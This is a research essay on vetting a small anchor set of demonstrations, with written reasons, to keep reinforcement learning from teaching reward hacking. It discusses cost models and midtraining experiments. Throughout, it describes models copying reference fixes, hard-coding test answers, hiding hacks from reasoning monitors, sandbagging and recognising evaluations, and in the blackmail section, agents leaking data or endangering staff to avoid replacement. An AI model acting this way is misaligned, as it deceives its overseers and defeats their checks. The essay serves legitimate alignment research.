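Reviewers have to check that the demonstration follows the intent of the instruction and that a model could have scored at least as well by cheating. The developer has to add the second check, because ordinary quality control gives reviewers no reason to look for a shortcut that nobody took.

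### A checking procedure

Someone who does the task professionally should write the demonstration, either from scratch or by correcting one of the model's attempts. Two other people with different skills then review it. One should know the subject well enough to notice, for example, that a medical summary omits an allergy. The other should be good at exploiting graders.

Both reviewers need to see the instruction, the files and tools available to the model, the grader, every action in order, and the final result. The result alone can be misleading because copied code looks just like good work. In the early *Maco-RL* run, models copied reference solutions from package caches. For a 2026 article for the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI labs and at companies that build RL environments. One researcher described a similar trick, where a model searches later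 versions of a software project for the fix.

The review could go as follows:

1. Before opening the demonstration, each reviewer reads the instruction and writes a sentence or two on what it asks for. If their answers differ, the instruction is ambiguous, and the writer rewords it or drops the task.
2. The reviewers go through the actions and ask whether the person who gave the instruction would object to any of them.
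3. One reviewer writes a cheating solution and runs both it and the demonstration through the real grader. The cheat should score at least as high as the honest work.
4. The current model attempts the task several times under a prompt that permits gaming the grader, to see whether it finds the shortcut without help.

For a coding task, the cheat in step 3 may be a few lines of hard-coded answers. For a medical summary, it may be the same summary padded with key terms. If the cheat fails, the demonstration may still be a useful ordinary example, but the developer shouldn't count it as one that separates the readings. Step 4 matters because a model that can't find the cheat would do the task properly under either reading, so the likelihood ratio returns to 1.

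A stronger check is a blind solve, in which another person does the task without seeing the demonstration. One founder told Barber and Denain that this is how to tell a very hard task from an impossible one when no model succeeds. It takes as much work as doing the task again, so the developer might keep it for tasks that the current model never completes honestly.

Reviewers will sometimes disagree. In OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), three software developers independently rated each problem in a coding benchmark for faults, on a scale from 0 to 3. OpenAI kept only the most severe of the three ratings, so a single serious objection was enough to remove a problem. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of professional tasks from 44 occupations, experts instead revised each task after every round of comments. Each task went through at least three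 human reviews and an average of five.

The two approaches combine well. If either reviewer objects, the demonstration stays out of the set, but the writer may revise it and send it back to both. If the reviewers still disagree about what the instruction meant, someone with authority over the model's behaviour should decide and record the reason, so that similar cases are decided the same way.

Reviewers should answer narrow questions. When pairs of GDPval experts judged the same comparison between a model's work and a person's, they agreed only 71% of the time, counting a tie as half. Reviewers could disagree just as often about whether a summary is good, but they would probably agree far more often about whether it contains a false statement.

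### What past reviews missed

SWE-bench Verified is the best-documented case of people vetting tasks for AI, and it shows how much a careful review can miss. The original SWE-bench consists of real bugs from open-source Python projects, with tests that check whether a model has fixed them. OpenAI hired 93 experienced Python developers to check 1,699 of these problems. Each applicant had to pass a test based on 50 problems that OpenAI's own engineers had carefully labelled.

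The reviewers flagged 38.3% of the problems for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject correct solutions. OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the problems for these and other faults, then chose the 500 in SWE-bench Verified from the rest.

Epoch AI later estimated that 5% to 10% of those 500 problems were still flawed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a larger audit that found more. It covered 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in about 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

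These were the problems most likely to be faulty, so 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole set. But even if the other 362 problems were perfect, 16% of the vetted set was flawed. In one case, the tests required a function name that the description never mentioned. A reviewer could have found this by comparing the tests with the description, but it is much easier to notice after a model has written several good solutions and all of them have failed. The developer should look closely at any of the model's attempts on which the grader and the reviewers disagree.

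SWE-bench Pro, the successor benchmark, had the same problem. According to The Decoder, OpenAI found that roughly 30% of its 731 public tasks were broken because tests written for one specific change were too strict.

Most of these faults led graders to reject good work, but the main risk to an anchor set is that reviewers will accept bad work. The 2024 reviewers could report an easily gamed test only in a free-text field, and OpenAI gives no count of such reports. The audits are therefore better evidence of how often careful people overlook problems in general than of how often they overlook shortcuts.

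The 2026 audit also gives a reason to avoid public tasks. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem description, for at least some problems. A model that remembers the fix can write it without searching, and a reviewer reading its actions will see only quick, competent work. GDPval's experts wrote their tasks privately, which costs more but reduces this risk.

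### What a 2% miss rate leaves behind

Suppose 2% of the demonstrations that pass review are flawed. A set of 100 would then contain two flawed ones on average, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. The developer should plan for a few errors.

A few scattered errors in the demonstrations are probably tolerable. In the earlier calculation, an honest separating demonstration multiplied the odds in favour of the intended reading by 9, so one that takes the shortcut divides them by 9. If the odds start at 50 to 1 against, five good demonstrations bring them to about 1,180 to 1 in favour, while four good ones and a bad one bring them to about 15 to 1 in favour. In *Right in the Right Way*, a tenth of the demonstrations contained hacks, but the trained model still hacked very little.

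Errors repeated across demonstrations are more dangerous than isolated ones. If neither reviewer knows that the model can read a project's later versions, every bug-fixing demonstration may use them, and the set will teach the model that this is allowed. Rotating reviewer pairs within a family makes this less likely.

Even 2% may be optimistic. In SWE-bench Verified, at least about 7% of the flawed problems got past all three reviewers, if the 500 chosen problems were typical of those that passed. At that miss rate, the developer would reach 2% only if no more than about 23% of the drafts were flawed before review.

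The developer can measure how often reviewers miss faulty demonstrations by planting some among the real ones. The cheating solutions from step 3 work well for this because someone has already written them and confirmed that they fool the grader. If the reviewers catch all of 50 planted cheats, the developer can be about 95% confident that they miss fewer than 6% of cheats of that kind. To show with the same confidence that they miss fewer than 2%, the reviewers would have to catch all of about 150. Neither result would apply to kinds of cheats that weren't planted.

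### A cost model

The cost of the set depends on the number of families F, the number of demonstrations in each k, the hourly wage w, the hours needed to write one demonstration, and the number and length of the reviews:

cost = F · k · w · (writing hours + reviews × hours per review).

As an illustration, let a demonstration take two hours to write and one hour for each of two reviews, at $100 an hour. It then costs $400, and the developer's set of 100 costs $40,000. The table shows how the bill grows with the number of families:

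| Task families | 5 demonstrations in each | 30 demonstrations in each |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $10,000 | $60,000 |
| 20 | $40,000 | $240,000 |
| 50 | $100,000 | $600,000 |
| 100 | $200,000 | $1,200,000 |

Vetting one demonstration for each of the 10,000 tasks would cost $4 million.

The table leaves out the cost of starting a new family, which includes finding people who know the subject and teaching them the tools and the grader. If this takes 20 hours, or $2,000, a family with five demonstrations costs $4,000 instead of $2,000. Twenty families with five demonstrations each would cost $80,000, and five families with 20 each would cost $50,000. The $30,000 difference is a reason to cover fewer families, though a model that hacks in the 15 uncovered families could easily cost more than that.

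The GDPval figures suggest that two hours is too short for much professional work. On the 220 tasks OpenAI published, an expert needed an average of 404 minutes to do the task, and a grader needed 109 minutes to assess a model's attempt. Doing one such task and reviewing it twice would take about 10.4 hours, or $1,040 at the assumed wage, and 100 of them would cost about $104,000, not including the time to invent the tasks. But a quarter of the published tasks take less than two and a half hours, so a developer who chooses short tasks can stay close to the original estimate.

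The assumed wage is higher than GDPval's, which is roughly $50 an hour. GDPval uses median wages for each occupation to value the 404 minutes at $361 and the review at $86. According to the paper, this probably understates the cost of its experts, who averaged 14 years of experience.

Market prices are in the same range. Barber and Denain's interviewees put the usual price of an RL task at $200 to $2,000, though especially complex software tasks can cost $20,000. The buyer gets a prompt and a grader instead of a vetted demonstration, but the work is similar. Exclusive deals cost four to five times as much as shared ones. Environments cost more than tasks. SemiAnalysis reports about $20,000 for a copy of a website that agents can practise on, and one of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned around $300,000 for a good replica of a product like Slack. The developer in the running example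 already has environments for all 20 families and can avoid this expense.

Rejected drafts could raise the cost more than wages do. If reviewers rejected drafts at the rate SWE-bench Verified's reviewers rejected problems, the developer would need about 315 drafts to end up with 100, at a cost of $126,000. The actual cost should be lower, because the developer's writers know the criteria and can revise their drafts, while OpenAI was screening problems that hadn't been written for the purpose.

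These amounts are small compared with computing costs. Barber and Denain cite an estimate by the company Mechanize that a developer spends about $2,400 on computation for each task during RL training. At that rate, training on 10,000 tasks would cost $24 million. The $40,000 set would add less than 0.2% to that, and even vetting a demonstration for every task would add about a sixth.

People's time is harder to find. A full set of 10,000 would take 40,000 hours, or about 20 years of full-time work for one person. Barber and Denain's interviewees describe quality control as the main obstacle to growth. One said that finding experts is not that hard but managing them is, and another asked how a company can be sure its contractors aren't "just using LLMs". A contractor who secretly uses a model to write the demonstrations could put that model's shortcuts into the set. Even a full set would leave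 the model's new attempts during RL unchecked.

### Replacing some of the reviewers with a model

A language model can do part of the reviewing at almost no cost. Patwardhan and colleagues used OpenAI models to screen each submitted task for errors and omissions, and told the experts to treat the models' comments as suggestions. This is safe because the model can point out faults but can't approve anything.

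Letting a model approve demonstrations requires more evidence. The automated grader for GDPval agreed with human experts 66% of the time, close to the 71% agreement between experts. But the grader, which was based on GPT-5, agreed with experts less often on work from OpenAI's more capable models. Patwardhan and colleagues cite earlier evidence that models favour their own answers. A model that reviews demonstrations it wrote may approve them because they match its own habits.

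*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) is the most detailed recent work on getting more use out of limited expert judgement. Ye and Benton study "fuzzy" tasks, which have no objective test, and assume that experts can judge the results well but have time for only a few. A weaker model learns to grade results from the experts' written comments. They then use RL to train another copy of the weaker model on those grades, and collect new comments from the experts as the copy's output changes during training.

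They tried this on short stories written by Qwen3-8B and plans for alignment experiments written by Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. They measured success against the improvement the models made when the expert graded everything. For Qwen, fine-tuning the grader on the comments recovered about 80% of that improvement with up to 20 times fewer expert judgements, and all of it with three times fewer. For Haiku, it recovered all of the improvement with ten times fewer.

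Putting the expert's guidance in the grader's prompt was cheaper but recovered about 35% in both cases. For Haiku, this was no better than using the grader without expert help, which recovered 39%.

The savings are less useful to the developer than they sound. Grading everything took around 100,000 judgements, and even the lightest version of the fine-tuning method started with 3,000 and added 1,500 in each round. The researchers also needed about 1,000 judgements to measure clearly how well the grader agreed with the expert. If each took a person an hour, that measurement alone would cost $100,000, two and a half times as much as the whole anchor set. The "expert" in these experiments was a stronger Claude model, and human experts may be less consistent.

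One of the findings does apply to a small set. Graders trained on the expert's written comments stayed reliable much longer than a grader trained only on the expert's scores. With the score-trained grader, the model's grade was rising within 200 steps of RL while the expert's opinion of its work fell. The comments worked just as well without the scores. Reviewers of an anchor set should therefore write down what they objected to and why, since those notes may later help to train a grader.

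A model grader's errors are less likely to be exploited when the grader only screens finished demonstrations than when its scores are used as a reward. The risk rises again if the developer has a model generate 50 attempts at a task and keeps the highest-scoring one, which may have earned its score by exploiting those errors.

Replacing one of the two human reviews with a model's would save only $10,000 for a set of 100 demonstrations, which is a poor reason to accept more errors. The saving would be $60,000 for 30 demonstrations in each of 20 families. In that case, the developer could test the model on the planted cheats, as with the human reviewers, before deciding whether to use it.

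### Reading the model's reasoning

If the demonstrations come from the model's own attempts, reviewers can also read the reasoning it wrote before each action, as the October 2025 proposal required. The reasoning can show why the model took an action when the action alone doesn't make that clear. For example, a model may open a test file to understand the requirements or to copy the expected answers, and it often writes down its reason.

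But reasoning that never mentions a hack is weaker evidence, particularly if training has discouraged the model from mentioning one. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes an analysis from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) of a training run in which the model's written reasoning affected its reward. During the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less common in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

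In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. The pressure on the reasoning therefore probably caused the silence about hacking. The run was small and didn't produce a released model, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere.

Penalising a model for its reasoning during RL can teach it to hide that reasoning, because it can avoid the penalty either by hacking less or by writing about hacking less. Rejecting a demonstration for its reasoning doesn't carry this risk, because the reviewer discards it before training and the model gets no signal from it.

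Filtering can still leave hacks in the set. Suppose 30 of 100 attempts contain hacks, and reviewers who read only the reasoning discard every attempt that mentions one. If the reasoning omits 11.2% of the hacks, about 5% of the remaining attempts contain one. If it omits 36.4%, about 13% do. The reasoning mentions none of these remaining hacks, so a model that imitates the set would learn to hack without mentioning it.

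Repeated filtering also starts to resemble a penalty. If the developer trains on the attempts that pass, generates new attempts with the trained model, and filters those too, each round favours whatever the reviewers can't see. The developer should therefore collect attempts from a model whose reasoning has never affected its reward, and filter them only once.

The reviewers should judge the actions before they read the reasoning, so that a plausible explanation doesn't make a suspicious action look innocent. They can then use the reasoning only to reject demonstrations that had seemed honest.

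## Adding written reasons to the demonstrations

A demonstration shows what the model should do, but not why. Suppose a demonstrated bug fix follows the request and fails a test that contradicts the request. The developer meant "do what was asked", but the fix also fits "distrust odd-looking tests" and "do what was asked in coding only". One sentence of explanation could distinguish the intended reading from the other two: "The person needs a function that works on any list, and the test is only a rough check of that." This gives a reason that also applies to other tasks, such as writing a medical summary. It doesn't rule out "please whoever chose these demonstrations", because a model seeking approval could write the same sentence.

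*Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* (2021) tested a similar idea on much simpler systems, giving written explanations to agents learning by RL. An explanation had to supply what the agent was missing, so the most useful kind varied by task. In some tasks, describing the properties of objects helped more than explaining the reward. In tasks where the agents had to learn to experiment, only explanations of the reward led to any learning on the hard levels, and adding the descriptions then helped further.

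Developers have put reasons in the thinking a language model writes before it acts, in the part of its response that people read, and, most controversially, in separate documents that the model trains on before any demonstrations.

### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) argues that a model trained only on labelled examples has to work out the underlying standard for itself, which uses data inefficiently and leaves the boundaries unclear. OpenAI instead trained its o-series reasoning models on the text of its safety policies. Such a text is a model spec, a written document stating how a model should behave, also called a constitution. The method has five steps:

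1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, using no safety data.
2. Put the relevant policy in the system prompt and have the model answer, so that its reasoning refers to the policy.
3. Discard poor answers with the help of a reward model that can see the policy, and delete the policy from the remaining prompts.
4. Fine-tune the model on these examples, so that it learns to recall the policy without seeing it.
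5. Continue with RL, using the same reward model.

People don't have to write the answers or the reasoning. The resulting model, o1, did much better than GPT-4o on a range of safety tests. But the two models differ in so many ways that the comparison can't show how much the policy text contributed.

In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) tested how much the reasoning adds to the answers. They had DeepSeek-R1 respond to harmful requests with a safety policy in its prompt, and selected 1,000 examples that GPT-4o had given full marks. They fine-tuned models on either the complete examples or the answers alone. Three reasoning models scored an average of 18.5 points higher on safety when the examples included the reasoning, though the gap shrank from 36.2 points in the smallest model to 5.1 in the largest. Three ordinary chat models did slightly better when trained on the answers alone.

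Format could explain part of this result. A reasoning model trained on bare answers is being trained on an unfamiliar format, as is a chat model trained on long deliberation. The result is good evidence for keeping demonstrations in the model's usual format, but weaker evidence that the reasons themselves made the difference.

OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, later used the method against covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. They trained o3 and o4-mini to reason about a general spec that forbids them. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) reports that o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4%. But Apollo Research found that o4-mini mentioned being evaluated in 5.5% of samples after the training, up from 0.9%, so the models may have improved partly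 by recognising tests.

The researchers then gave the retrained o4-mini further capabilities training. In one test, it deliberately underperformed in 14 of 600 samples, up from none before. According to an earlier draft of the paper, none of the 14 cited the spec, and in many the model reasoned about how the test would be graded. The rise is small, but an anchor set has to prevent this kind of failure, because ordinary RL had shifted the model's reasoning from the written standard back to the grader.

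### Model spec midtraining

Model spec midtraining, a method from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, trains a model between pretraining and fine-tuning on machine-written documents that discuss its spec, including the reasons for it. The model then trains on demonstrations. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) proposes the method as a remedy for underspecification.

Their simplest experiment used chats in which the assistant prefers some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. These preferences could come from a liking for affordable things, from a liking for American things, or from nothing beyond taste in cheese. Li and colleagues proceeded as follows:

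1. They wrote two specs that gave the same cheese preferences different reasons, affordability in one and loyalty to America in the other.
2. They generated documents from each spec. The published pro-America documents include a survey of the food preferences of Llama, Meta's AI assistant, and a review of a Monterey Jack under its name.
3. They trained one copy of the Llama 3.1 8B base model on each set of documents.
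4. They fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese chats.

The first copy then preferred more affordable options in art, transport and fashion. The second took more pro-America positions on economic and cultural questions. Models trained on the documents but not the cheese chats showed the intended values less strongly.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment on six models and asked whether the documents had really changed what the model learned from the cheese. Documents praising affordability could make a model favour affordable things without any help from the chats. If T is the strength of the value in the finished model, the documents have changed the lesson of the chats only if

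T(both) − T(chats only) − T(documents only) + T(neither) > 0.

For example, if the chats alone raised the value by 5 points, the documents alone by 10, and both together by 15, the result would be zero. Of the 12 results, covering two values in each of six models, six were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero. For Llama, the model in the original demonstration, the effect appeared for America but not for affordability. Baines and colleagues had to reconstruct some of the materials and trained each version only once, but their results suggest that the clean split between the two copies depends heavily on the model and the value.

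### From cheese to blackmail

The results on serious misconduct are stronger. Li and colleagues tested models as email agents at a company. The agent discovers that it may be replaced and could prevent this by, for example, leaking company data or endangering an employee. The spec for this experiment explains how fear of termination can distort judgement and why a model with limited knowledge should distrust the idea that the ends justify the means. It also draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The demonstrations were simple conversations with no tools.

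| Training | Misconduct, Qwen2.5-32B | Misconduct, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None of the added training | 68% | 54% |
| Demonstrations with reasoning, as in deliberative alignment | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then demonstrations | 5% | 7% |

Baines and colleagues obtained similar figures, both from the released models and from versions they trained themselves. Li and colleagues also found that training on documents and then on demonstrations without private reasoning worked better than training only on demonstrations with reasoning. This helps developers who want to keep the model's reasoning informative, because they can put the reasons in the documents without training the model's private reasoning directly.

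The documents also reduced the number of demonstrations needed. Li and colleagues varied that number from 1,250 to 80,000 while keeping the documents fixed at 41 million tokens. With the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times fewer demonstrations to reach the same result. Qwen3 needed about 60 times fewer if the demonstrations had no reasoning and 10 times fewer if they did. If these reductions held for smaller sets, 100 demonstrations with the documents could match 1,000 to 6,000 without them. But nobody tested fewer than 1,250, and these figures exclude the 41 million tokens of documents, which required little human time but a good deal of computation.

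The advantage also shrinks with more demonstrations. With enough demonstrations that included reasoning, Qwen3 showed almost no misconduct with or without the documents. Li and colleagues note that the test could no longer distinguish the methods at that level. Midtraining may therefore help most when demonstrations are scarce, as they are in an anchor set.

### Rules, more rules or reasons

Li and colleagues wrote three specs around the same five rules to see which kind of text works best. The first contained only the rules, the second also explained the values behind them, and the third broke them down into more detailed rules to match the second in length. Both longer specs led to less misconduct than the short one.

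The explanations helped more clearly against what the researchers call policy misuse, where a model reinterprets its own rules to justify a harmful action. With the bare rules, Qwen2.5 did this in 20% of cases. Detailed rules lowered the figure to 12%, and explanations lowered it to 2%. For Qwen3, the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%. For example, a model given only the rule "don't edit the tests" could still decide that replacing the test runner is allowed, while an explanation of what tests are for gives it a reason to avoid both.

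Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, found almost no such advantage. They trained copies of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, each on one of three constitutions that shared five rules, including never gaming an evaluation. The first constitution gave no reasons. The second stated that the rules apply because the constitution assigns them. The third derived four of the rules from the fifth, which was to be pro-America. When the researchers asked the models trained on the second and third constitutions to explain their choices, each gave the motive it had been trained on.

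Khursheed and colleagues then applied RL that rewarded breaking the rules. On coding tasks with hackable graders, the models with assigned rules and those with value-based rules learned to hack the graders to about the same extent. After separate RL that rewarded answering harmful requests, all three kinds of model were about equally likely to argue that their rules didn't apply.

The reasons in the two experiments differed greatly in quality. Li and colleagues explained what goes wrong when a model breaks a rule. The pro-America constitution told the model to avoid harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust, and a model can easily think of harm that wouldn't affect that lead. Khursheed and colleagues also ran the training only once for each constitution, so they could have missed a small difference. But their test is closer to the developer's problem, because the reward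 opposed the rules. Even a good reason may fail when the grader rewards the model for ignoring it.

### Reasons inside the response

The experiments in *Teaching Claude Why* put reasons in the response itself. Training on the first transcripts, in which the assistant resisted temptation, lowered misconduct to 15%. To get better responses, Kutasov and colleagues added an instruction to the prompt while generating them, for example to act transparently and oppose deception, and deleted it before training. The assistant still resisted temptation, but it spent more of its response weighing its obligations. Training on these transcripts lowered misconduct to about 3%.

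Both sets showed the right action, so the improvement must have come from the rest of the response. The number of examples doesn't explain it, because the researchers repeated some of the comparisons with exactly 8,000 transcripts in each set and got similar results. They had turned off the model's private reasoning, so all the reasons were in text a user would see.

The much smaller set of advice conversations, which worked just as well, has examples of good reasons. In one, a security architect for a power grid asks how far to raise the limit on automated defences, because attackers exploit the time staff take to approve a response. The assistant declines to choose a number, explains why an earlier automated outage matters, and suggests allowing small, reversible actions immediately while people approve the larger ones. Its answer connects a general principle about human oversight to the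 details of the case.

Claude wrote these conversations in stages. Misconduct rose to only 2% when the team left out the stage that improved the user's message, but to 19% when they left out the final rewriting of the response. The unrevised responses also gave advice and reasons, and Claude had been told to follow the constitution when writing them. Including reasons was therefore not enough, and most of the benefit depended on how well the reasons expressed the principle.

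Including unused tool definitions also helped in these experiments, though this had nothing to do with written reasons. The effect was small, and some of it may have come from the more varied system prompts that Kutasov and colleagues added at the same time. Listing some unneeded tools in a few chat demonstrations would still be sensible, so that the model is less likely to associate good conduct with chats that have no tools.

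The team also tried training on documents about Claude's constitution, together with stories about AIs that behave well. This lowered the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. When they turned the documents into questions and answers, the model learned the constitution less well. They suspect a model learns facts mainly from ordinary text and learns from chat how to use them.

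Finally, Kutasov and colleagues ran RL on several versions of a smaller Claude model. The versions that had trained on the constitution kept their advantage throughout. However, this RL rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also promoted. The researchers explicitly do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack in environments that encourage it.

### Where the effect faded

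OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, gives the main negative result. The researchers trained one copy of a model the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) describing AIs that choose the right action. They trained a second copy on documents in which the AIs choose the wrong action, and a third copy skipped this stage. All three then went through fine-tuning and RL on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions, with no safety training.

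On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the three models ranked as expected, though the differences were small. In more realistic conversations, the two midtrained models scored about the same on most tests, and on one test the model trained on documents about bad AIs behaved better. In tests with tools, including impossible coding tasks that encourage cheating, the three models' averages did not differ significantly. This may be because both sets of documents drew the model's attention to alignment, regardless of how the AIs in them behaved.

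In June 2026, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind reported a mixed result with Gemini 3 Flash. They wrote a list of good traits, then generated documents describing Gemini as having them and chats in which the assistant displayed them. They tested the model in unfamiliar situations, such as acting as a therapist whose client tries to get it to confirm a delusion. The chats improved results on all four safety tests. The documents improved results on most of the tests and often added to the benefit of the chats.

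Developing the documents took weeks of failed attempts, some of which badly damaged the model's abilities. Early versions of the model could list the traits when asked but didn't reliably show them in conversation. So if a developer checks an anchor set by asking the model to explain its principles, the model could give excellent answers and still cheat.

Baines and colleagues found the same gap in an experiment where a model assigns crews to trading runs for an invented shipping business, either by a charter of fairness rules or by the lowest price. They trained a model on 190 million tokens about the charter and then on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice. When the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. They then changed 2% of the examples (164) to favour the lower price over the charter. With this change, the model followed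 the charter only 13% of the time, although it still described and endorsed the charter about as readily as before.

The models also learned poorly from rules that came without demonstrations. The researchers demonstrated five of the charter's seven clauses and covered the other two only in the documents. The documents raised compliance with those two from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another. When the researchers removed worked examples of the two clauses from the documents and left only descriptions, much of the gain disappeared.

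### Comparing the set-ups

| Source | Text in midtraining | Training that followed | Effect of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Documents explaining the model's own spec | Conversations showing the same conduct | Large |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Documents about Claude's constitution, and stories | General chat data, then RL that rewarded harmlessness | Large and lasting |
| Google DeepMind | Documents about Gemini's traits | Chats showing the traits, mixed with ordinary data | Positive on most tests |
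| OpenAI | Articles and fiction about AIs in general | Fine-tuning and RL on reasoning tasks, no safety data | None that was consistent on realistic tests |
| Baines and colleagues | Documents about an invented charter | Examples of the task, with or without conflicting ones | Large, but 2% conflicting examples reversed it |

The lack of demonstrations probably explains part of OpenAI's result, since its model was trained on documents about good conduct but not on examples of it. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, documents alone also worked much less well than documents and demonstrations together. This can't be the whole explanation, because the Claude models improved after training on documents and a small amount of general chat data.

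The later RL is another likely cause. Anthropic's RL rewarded harmlessness, while OpenAI's rewarded correct answers to reasoning tasks and did not reward the model for retaining what it had read. Baines and colleagues tested the training method more directly. With ordinary fine-tuning on ambiguous examples, the charter documents made one model follow the charter 34 percentage points more often. With RL on the same kind of task and no private reasoning, the difference was 8 points. When they let the model reason, it sometimes quoted the charter but still chose the cheaper crew.

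Which AI the documents describe may also matter. OpenAI used invented AIs with names such as Astra, while the documents from Anthropic and Google DeepMind were mostly about the model itself. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in a test scenario had a name other than Claude, which suggests that a model doesn't automatically apply lessons about one character to another. But Kutasov and colleagues also got some benefit from stories about fictional AIs, so this is a weaker explanation. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time.

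The developer's plan most resembles the cases where the effect faded. In the early *Maco-RL* run, about 12% of attempts contained a hack that the grader could reward, six times the share of conflicting examples that overrode the charter. The comparison is rough, and the effect of a well-explained spec may last longer. When Baines and colleagues made 2% of Li and colleagues' demonstrations contradict the spec, misconduct in Qwen2.5 was 31% with midtraining and 65% without. When 20% contradicted the spec, midtraining no longer kept misconduct below the model's original rate.

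The charter experiment is also encouraging, because if 164 examples can outweigh 190 million tokens of explanation, a few demonstrations that distinguish between two motives can have a lot of influence. The developer should therefore spend most of the effort on the demonstrations and use written reasons to extend them to tasks they don't cover.

### What to write beside each example

For each of the 100 demonstrations, the writer can add a short note of perhaps 50 to 150 words. Google DeepMind's team settled three questions before generating each document: which trait it should show, how the trait appears in the model's actions, and why those actions show it. The same questions suit an anchor set, with the intended reading in place of the trait. For a coding task, the note might be:

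> The person wants a function that returns the first element of each sublist, whatever the list. The test is there to catch mistakes and uses only one list, so a function that hard-codes the expected values would pass it but fail on other lists. If the person had asked for a placeholder with fixed values, hard-coding would be right.

For a medical summary whose grader counts key terms, it might be:

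> A doctor will read this before deciding on treatment and needs the important facts quickly. Good summaries usually contain the key terms, which is why the grader counts them. Adding terms that the patient's case doesn't call for would raise the count but make the summary harder to use.

Both notes start from what the person needs and treat the test or count as a rough measure of it. The model has to apply this shared idea to task families with no demonstrations. If a note contained only the rule "never hard-code test values", the model could not apply it to a summary.

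The notes shouldn't cite reviewers, the developer's approval or the chance of being caught as reasons. "A reviewer would reject this" is true, but it teaches the model to please reviewers. For the same reason, the writer should mention the grader only to explain what it is meant to measure.

The last sentence of the coding note gives the cases where the reason doesn't apply. Google DeepMind's researchers suspect that such limits matter, although they didn't test them separately. In an early attempt to teach good judgement about when to act, they used many examples in which the assistant asked for clarification. Each example was reasonable, but together they taught the model to always ask, even when the question was "What is 1+1?". The researchers now use a language model to find and count recurring patterns in the data. A person can read 100 notes in one sitting and rewrite any phrase or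 argument that recurs often.

A language model can help draft the notes. Results from Anthropic and Google DeepMind both suggest using the best available model to criticise and rewrite each draft against the written principles, since this stage contributed most. The two people who vetted the demonstration should then check that the note gives the real reason for what happened. If writing and checking each note takes half an hour, the notes for all 100 demonstrations add $5,000 to the earlier estimate of $40,000.

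The response doesn't have to include the full note. Someone who asked for a bug fix doesn't want an essay on the purpose of tests, and a model trained on such essays would write them for other users too. In most demonstrations, a sentence or two in the final message is enough, such as "I followed your description, so the third test still fails; it expects the last element instead of the first."

For a reasoning model, the developer can use the note as OpenAI used its policies. The model attempts the task with the note in its prompt, reviewers choose an attempt that passes the earlier checks, and the developer deletes the note before training. This keeps the reasoning in the model's own style. But the model may learn to recite the right reasons whatever it does, as in the charter experiment, which would make its reasoning less useful for catching hacks. A developer who relies on monitoring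 that reasoning may prefer to keep it in the training examples but leave it out of the loss, so that the model isn't trained to reproduce it.

Midtraining is harder to fit into the running example. The developer could have a model expand the 100 notes into millions of tokens of articles, discussions and case studies, but training on these works best before a model has learned to chat. Google DeepMind's team had more success starting from a pretrained model, because starting from a finished one tended to damage skills such as using tools. If the developer has only a finished chat model, the notes are more useful in the demonstrations.

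## Combining the anchor set with fine-tuning or reinforcement learning

The developer now has 100 vetted demonstrations with their notes, and 10,000 tasks whose graders vary in quality. The developer can train on the demonstrations before, during or after the main training run, and can give them extra weight to offset their small number. These choices matter because the main run may keep rewarding shortcuts avoided in the demonstrations.

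### Before, during or after the main run

Training on the anchors before RL is the simplest option. The developer can check the result before running any RL, and RL then starts from a model that tends to work honestly. *Countdown-Code* gives good evidence that the starting point matters. It fine-tuned models on 15,599 puzzle solutions from o4-mini, about 1.2% of which cheated by tampering with the files, and then ran RL with a reward that accepted tampering. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did not learn to cheat from RL alone. After the fine-tuning it still hardly cheated, but RL then raised its cheating rate to over 96%.

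When the researchers deleted the cheating solutions before fine-tuning, cheating stayed near zero throughout RL. The model solved about 78% of the puzzles honestly, more than with any other remedy they tried. This doesn't prove that honest examples protect a model, because six of the eight models they put through RL without any fine-tuning never learned to cheat either. The other two did, so a model can pick up cheating from RL alone. A low cheating rate just after fine-tuning is also weak evidence that a model won't cheat later, since the contaminated models had one too.

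Deletion worked in that experiment because an exact check could identify every cheat. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) reports that deletion was less successful against habits that Gemini picks up from fine-tuning, including blackmail in a contrived test and confusion about dates. For some small sets of prompts, replacing the responses with another model's removed these habits, but deleting the prompts did not. If the data already contains a bad response to a task that a vetted demonstration covers, the developer should replace that response with the demonstration.

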